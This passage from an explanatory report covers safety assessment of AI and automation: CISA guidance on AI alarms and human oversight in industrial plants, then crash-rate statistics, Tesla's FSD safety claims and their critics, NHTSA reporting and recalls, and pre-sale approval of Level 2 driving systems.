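The guidance is less definite about how many false alarms are too many. In its hypothetical example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner requires false alarms to be "rare" but sets numerical targets only for downtime, maintenance costs and equipment performance. The system could cut downtime by the required 25 per cent and still interrupt operators constantly with false alarms.

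False alarms are more acceptable in predictions made a month ahead than in emergency alarms. Suppose 200 generators each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next month, and an AI system catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy machines. It flags about 12 generators, of which about two will fail. A maintenance team can inspect 12 generators in a month, but a control-room operator could not investigate 12 emergency alarms at once to find the two real ones.

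CISA also foresees plants moving from fixed limits towards AI that detects unusual patterns. This could reveal faults that a controller is masking. But a message that reports only unusual plant behaviour fails the first test for an alarm, because the operator can't tell from it what to do. Until the system can suggest a cause and something to check, these messages should go to an engineer who has time to investigate.

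The agencies are stricter about decisions. They say AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because it can produce plausible but false information. They advise owners to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice. They also want plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Models have become more capable since December 2025, but Kelly and colleagues still found the best ones inconsistent on easy questions.

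A human supervisor is a weak safeguard if their only information comes from the AI. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses, and warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. At Milford Haven, an AI that relied on the valve reading could have given a fluent but wrong explanation of the upset. With a flow measurement, the operators could have checked that explanation.

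The guidance reports no trials with operators. The automation that Jamieson and Skraaning tested on nuclear crews followed written procedures, so their results do not show how a crew would handle a wrong diagnosis presented with confidence. A plant owner can test this in a training simulator by giving the AI to half the crews, putting every crew through a realistic alarm flood, and having the AI name the wrong fault in some runs. The owner should measure how long each crew takes to make the plant safe, and how many crews with the AI operate the wrong valve on its advice.

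## Checking safety in service

A partly automated car can pass every test before it goes on sale and still do badly once drivers have grown used to it and the manufacturer has updated the software. An assessor therefore has to find out whether drivers crash less when they supervise the automation than when they drive the same cars on the same roads by hand. Automatic emergency braking should be on in both cases, because it works without the automation.

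Crash-rate comparisons that ignore road type can be badly misleading. Cicchino (2024) notes in *Convenience or safety system?* that interstate motorways carried 26 per cent of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads. If drivers used a feature only on interstates, driving with it would look about three times as safe as driving elsewhere, even if the feature had no effect.

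### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to settle much quickly. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. If a system's death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of covering *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* reaches 3. After *n* miles without a death, an assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident of this limit:

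death rate < 3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, a manufacturer needs 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system's death rate is below the US average. A thousand cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year under automation would take 21 years to drive that far. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. If the system works only on motorways, and the death rate there is half the average, the manufacturer needs 500 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below the motorway average.

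Small improvements take much longer to demonstrate. If a system's true death rate is 20 per cent below the average, the manufacturer needs data from roughly 4.5 billion miles of driving, including about 43 deaths, to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below average. The software would change many times while the manufacturer collected that data.

Assessors therefore count more common events, such as insurance claims and crashes that set off an airbag. This gives results sooner, but assessors can overlook the danger of a system that prevents many small collisions and occasionally hits a stationary car at 70 mph, as BlueCruise did.

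### Insurance claims and police reports

Most cars with partial automation also have automatic emergency braking, so a study has to separate their effects. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, tried this in 2021 with insurance claims for Nissan Rogues and for BMW and Mini cars (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Rogues with automatic braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with automatic braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Adding lane centring brought no significant further reduction. The extra gain from cruise control is doubtful, because BMW fitted those cars with a better braking system.

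Most insurance claims come from low-speed bumps on ordinary roads, so claims data could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, the types that partial automation might prevent. She also checked roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. If the automation reduced crashes, the reduction should have appeared on motorways but not on the slow roads.

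| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had only crash-avoidance features | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan, lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures | 11% lower, possibly by chance | No significant difference |

The Nissans with automation did better than those without it on all roads, but the gap was larger on slow roads, where the automation was mostly off. Something else probably explains the difference. Headlights are one candidate, since the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark and the cars with automation more often had good lights. Cicchino points out that it would have been easy to credit the automation without the slow roads as a check.

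The study could still have missed a benefit. Cicchino did not know whether the automation was on in any crash, and the systems were early designs. In a Volvo trial she cites, drivers used the system for only 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles on average. If a system halves crashes while it is on, but drivers use it for a fifth of their miles, total crashes fall by 10 per cent. The BMW result is compatible with a fall of that size, and also with a 17 per cent increase. The data show only that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit, which is a weaker claim than the IIHS president's comparison of partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

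By late October 2026, the IIHS (2026) had announced no newer crash study that isolates partial automation. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS, 2026), the newest related work, covers bundles of features on Mazdas. Cars with only automatic braking had 13 per cent fewer property-damage claims, and those with the fullest bundle had 39 per cent fewer. A manufacturer that compares new cars under automation with old cars that lack these features will attribute much of that reduction to the automation.

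### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla knows whether its automation was on before a crash because its cars send crash records to the company. It calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and "minor" if none fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving (FSD) if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

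Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas in North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars had automatic braking and other crash-avoidance features. The table shows miles per major collision, calculated from Tesla's mileage and daily crash averages.

| Road | With FSD | By hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
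| Motorways | 8.5 million | 4.7 million | 1.8 |
| Main roads | 6.9 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 |
| Busier town roads | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 |
| Minor local roads | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 |
| All roads | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

Part of the overall ratio of 2.5 comes from the choice of roads, since motorways made up 63 per cent of the miles driven with FSD and 46 per cent of those driven by hand. If the hand-driven miles had been on the same mix of roads, the ratio would have been about 2.0.

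Tesla's best-known claim, that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, depends on a much weaker comparison. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's estimate for all US drivers as one major collision every 660,000 miles. Against that, FSD's 5.0 million miles between major collisions looks 7.6 times as good.

Tesla calculates the national figure by dividing the miles driven on US roads by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The federal data do not separate motorways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company splits the national rate in the same proportions as the crash rates of its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. The US averages for each road type and for minor collisions are therefore based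 partly on Tesla's own cars.

### Objections to Tesla's figures

In May 2026, 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed the method for Reuters, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). One objection was that Tesla counts its own crashes only when a restraint deploys, but counts other vehicles' crashes when a vehicle needs towing, which happens in many milder crashes. Another was that the average US car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks its safety features.

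The US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June that Tesla's choices systematically inflate FSD's advantage (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that they asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them. Carscoops slightly overstates the problem when it writes that the national figure includes minor fender benders. The figure covers only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, though it includes the other vehicles in those crashes, however lightly damaged.

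These objections invalidate the comparison with the US average, but not the comparison between Teslas. Koopman criticises the second comparison too in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, using the company's figures from November 2025. Drivers may choose FSD for easier miles, and the system may switch itself off in sun glare, which leaves the hard miles to the driver. If a driver takes over in a difficult spot and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Tesla also publishes no figures for deaths.

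Some of these effects could be large. Suppose people crash three times as often per mile at night as by day, and FSD makes no difference to the crash rate. If 10 per cent of FSD miles and 30 per cent of manual miles are driven at night, FSD will still appear to prevent a quarter of crashes. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for darkness, weather, traffic or the complexity of the situation.

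Koopman concludes that the report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety in practice. The European evidence is somewhat better because it separates four kinds of road, and a twofold difference is harder to attribute to other factors than a small one. It still does not establish that switching FSD on makes a given journey safer.

Tesla could come close to settling whether FSD reduces major collisions by running a randomised trial. It could offer a free month of FSD to 500,000 randomly chosen owners who do not have it, and compare them with 500,000 who get no offer. It would count every major collision in both groups, whether FSD was on or not, so drivers' choices about when to use FSD would not bias the comparison. If each owner drove 1,000 miles, the group without the offer would have about 250 major collisions. If the other group used FSD for 40 per cent of its miles, and FSD halved collisions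 on those miles, it would have about 200, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash qualifies if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Manufacturers originally had one day to report the most serious cases, but since June 2025 they have had five days for all of them. NHTSA publishes most of the information, though Koopman notes that Tesla has relevant parts of its reports redacted.

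By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford had filed 35. A manufacturer has to report only the crashes it learns about, and Tesla learns of many because its cars report them automatically. The difference in counts therefore does not show that Teslas are more dangerous.

Ford mostly relies on people to tell it about crashes. The NTSB found that drivers or their representatives were the source of at least 16 of Ford's 35 crash reports. Ford learned of one crash from the NTSB and of another by searching social media. Its records list the car's data link as the source for two, but according to one of those descriptions, the driver reported the crash. Ford's data link does not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag firing.

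Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes in a billion miles. One learns of 95 per cent of them automatically, and the other learns of 10 per cent from customers. The first files 950 reports and the second 100, although their cars are equally safe. Dividing by miles does not correct the difference, because the count still omits the crashes that each manufacturer never learned about. A simple ranking by reported crashes would penalise the manufacturer with the better reporting system.

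The order does not require companies to report their mileage either. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) show in *Rise of the machines* how much work a fair comparison takes even when the mileage is available. They studied driverless cars, which have no supervisor and come under a separate part of the order. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police.

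Only Waymo had published its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes that met the standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven less. Nobody could make this comparison for Level 2 cars from the order's data, because the reports are too incomplete and manufacturers do not have to say how far people drive with the automation on or off.

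### What a car should record

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record how their automation was working. Its investigation of the two Fords shows why. One of Ford's two data programmes recorded nothing of the Philadelphia journey, and neither car stored the speed limit it had detected. A useful record would include:

- whether the automation was available, on, off or refusing to start, and which mode it was in;
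- every alert, with its time and its stage in the sequence;
- faults in the automation, the automatic braking and the driver monitoring;
- the driver's gaze over at least the last 30 seconds;
- steering, braking and acceleration, and whether each came from the driver or the car;
- the objects and the speed limit the car had detected;
- the software version;
- each takeover, including those that prevented a crash.

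The NTSB's recommendation covers the first three items, and the others would fill gaps in this kind of investigation. Takeover records are especially valuable because crashes alone cannot show whether the automation or the supervisor has changed. Suppose a fleet has 990 takeovers that prevented a crash and 10 crashes, so its drivers caught 99 per cent of dangerous failures. After an update, it has 40 such takeovers and 10 crashes over the same distance. The crash rate is unchanged, so a manufacturer that counts only crashes would miss that the automation now fails a twentieth as often and that drivers catch only 80 per cent of the failures.

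Someone has to sort takeovers by reason before using them to judge safety, since many drivers intervene for comfort or to change their route. An assessor can review a random sample of takeovers on video.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators had enough evidence in 109 crashes to judge how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of those, it had been in view for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given what it allowed them to do.

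In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars, almost every one it had sold with Autopilot, while disputing NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that did not require a garage visit. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update was meant to make drivers more likely to catch a failure, such as Autopilot not detecting a parked fire engine, but it did not change Autopilot's ability to detect one.

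NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA soon identified 20 of these crashes. It also had concerns from its own tests, and noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The second investigation was still open in late 2025.

Twenty crashes after the Autopilot update show that it did not completely solve the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare the crash rate per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. It should also measure how long drivers watch the road after an alert, because that could change within weeks, whereas a change in crashes may take years to detect. Alert counts would be ambiguous, since a stricter system gives the same driver more alerts.

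### Red lights and an override

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. The investigation concerns failures to obey traffic signals and stop signs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. The reports described some cars going through red lights and others entering lanes for oncoming traffic. Some drivers said they got no warning.

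Drivers at Level 2 must catch the car's mistakes, but a car that stops correctly at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red may leave its driver about a second to brake. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, and Tesla later took action to correct the problem there. When different drivers have the same failure in the same place, the automation is the most likely common cause. The drivers' attention may still explain why some of these failures led to crashes and others did not.

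A fatal crash in June 2026 shows the opposite mistake. A Tesla Model 3 left the road at high speed in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using automated driving assistance. A Tesla vice-president replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the impact. In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, according to Campbell's *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* (2026).

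If the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, this crash belongs in NHTSA's count of Level 2 crashes, even though the driver was overriding the system. A high count therefore does not mean that the automation caused each crash. The override also does not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake or misunderstood what the car was doing. An investigator has to establish separately what the automation did, what the driver did, and whether the design made the driver's mistake more likely. Neither the driver's first statement nor the manufacturer's was enough to establish these things.

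### Approval before sale

No US authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, which contain no general requirements for Level 2 systems. NHTSA can investigate a car once it is on sale and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Drivers get new features quickly under this system, but regulators may learn of a problem from crashes.

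Many other countries require approval before sale, and since September 2024 they have been able to use UN Regulation 171 for Level 2 systems. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that its system monitors whether the driver is engaged, issues escalating warnings and stays within set limits on what it does by itself. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring the system after sale and report safety problems to the authority.

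FSD did not fit these rules, so Tesla applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. That article allows new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe. Among other things, Tesla asked that FSD be allowed to start manoeuvres on all kinds of road without requiring hands on the wheel, to exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic, and to start a lane change even just after alerting an inattentive driver.

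The last request deserves the most scrutiny. Tesla argues that drivers are attentive, citing data that only 2.5 per cent of FSD lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of such a warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes in two months. A lack of warnings is also weak evidence of attention, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. Tesla adds that over 90 per cent of drivers in Europe made at least one relevant check before changing lanes, but the European figures come from its own engineering cars, and test staff probably supervise better than customers do.

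Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of FSD testing in eight European countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, this shows only that such collisions happen less than once in about 264,000 miles. People driving Teslas manually in North America average nearly 2 million miles between major collisions, so most drivers would also have covered 793,000 miles without one.

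The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing Tesla's crash data with the company, checking which crashes happened under FSD and removing duplicates. The audit makes the counts more trustworthy but does not account for differences between the two groups of drivers. RDW approved FSD in April 2026, and in June it was seeking EU-wide approval.

EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla gave its disputed US statistics to the Dutch and Swedish authorities. Carscoops adds that a Tesla manager told the Swedes that FSD could save 32,000 lives. That figure assumes that every vehicle in the United States is a Tesla using FSD, and it equals about four-fifths of US road deaths. Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

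China is moving towards stricter checks before sale. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, intended to apply from 2027. It would require track and road tests and the monitoring of drivers' hands and gaze. Earlier that year the government tightened its control of software updates, which manufacturers must register with the ministry before sending them to cars.

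Unlike the US approach, approval can catch a weak driver monitoring system before anyone buys the car. But no approval test is long enough to measure rare failures or to show how customers behave after a year, so every country still needs good crash data and the power to order changes. An approval applies only to the software the authority examined, so the authority should ask for a list of what each update makes worse.
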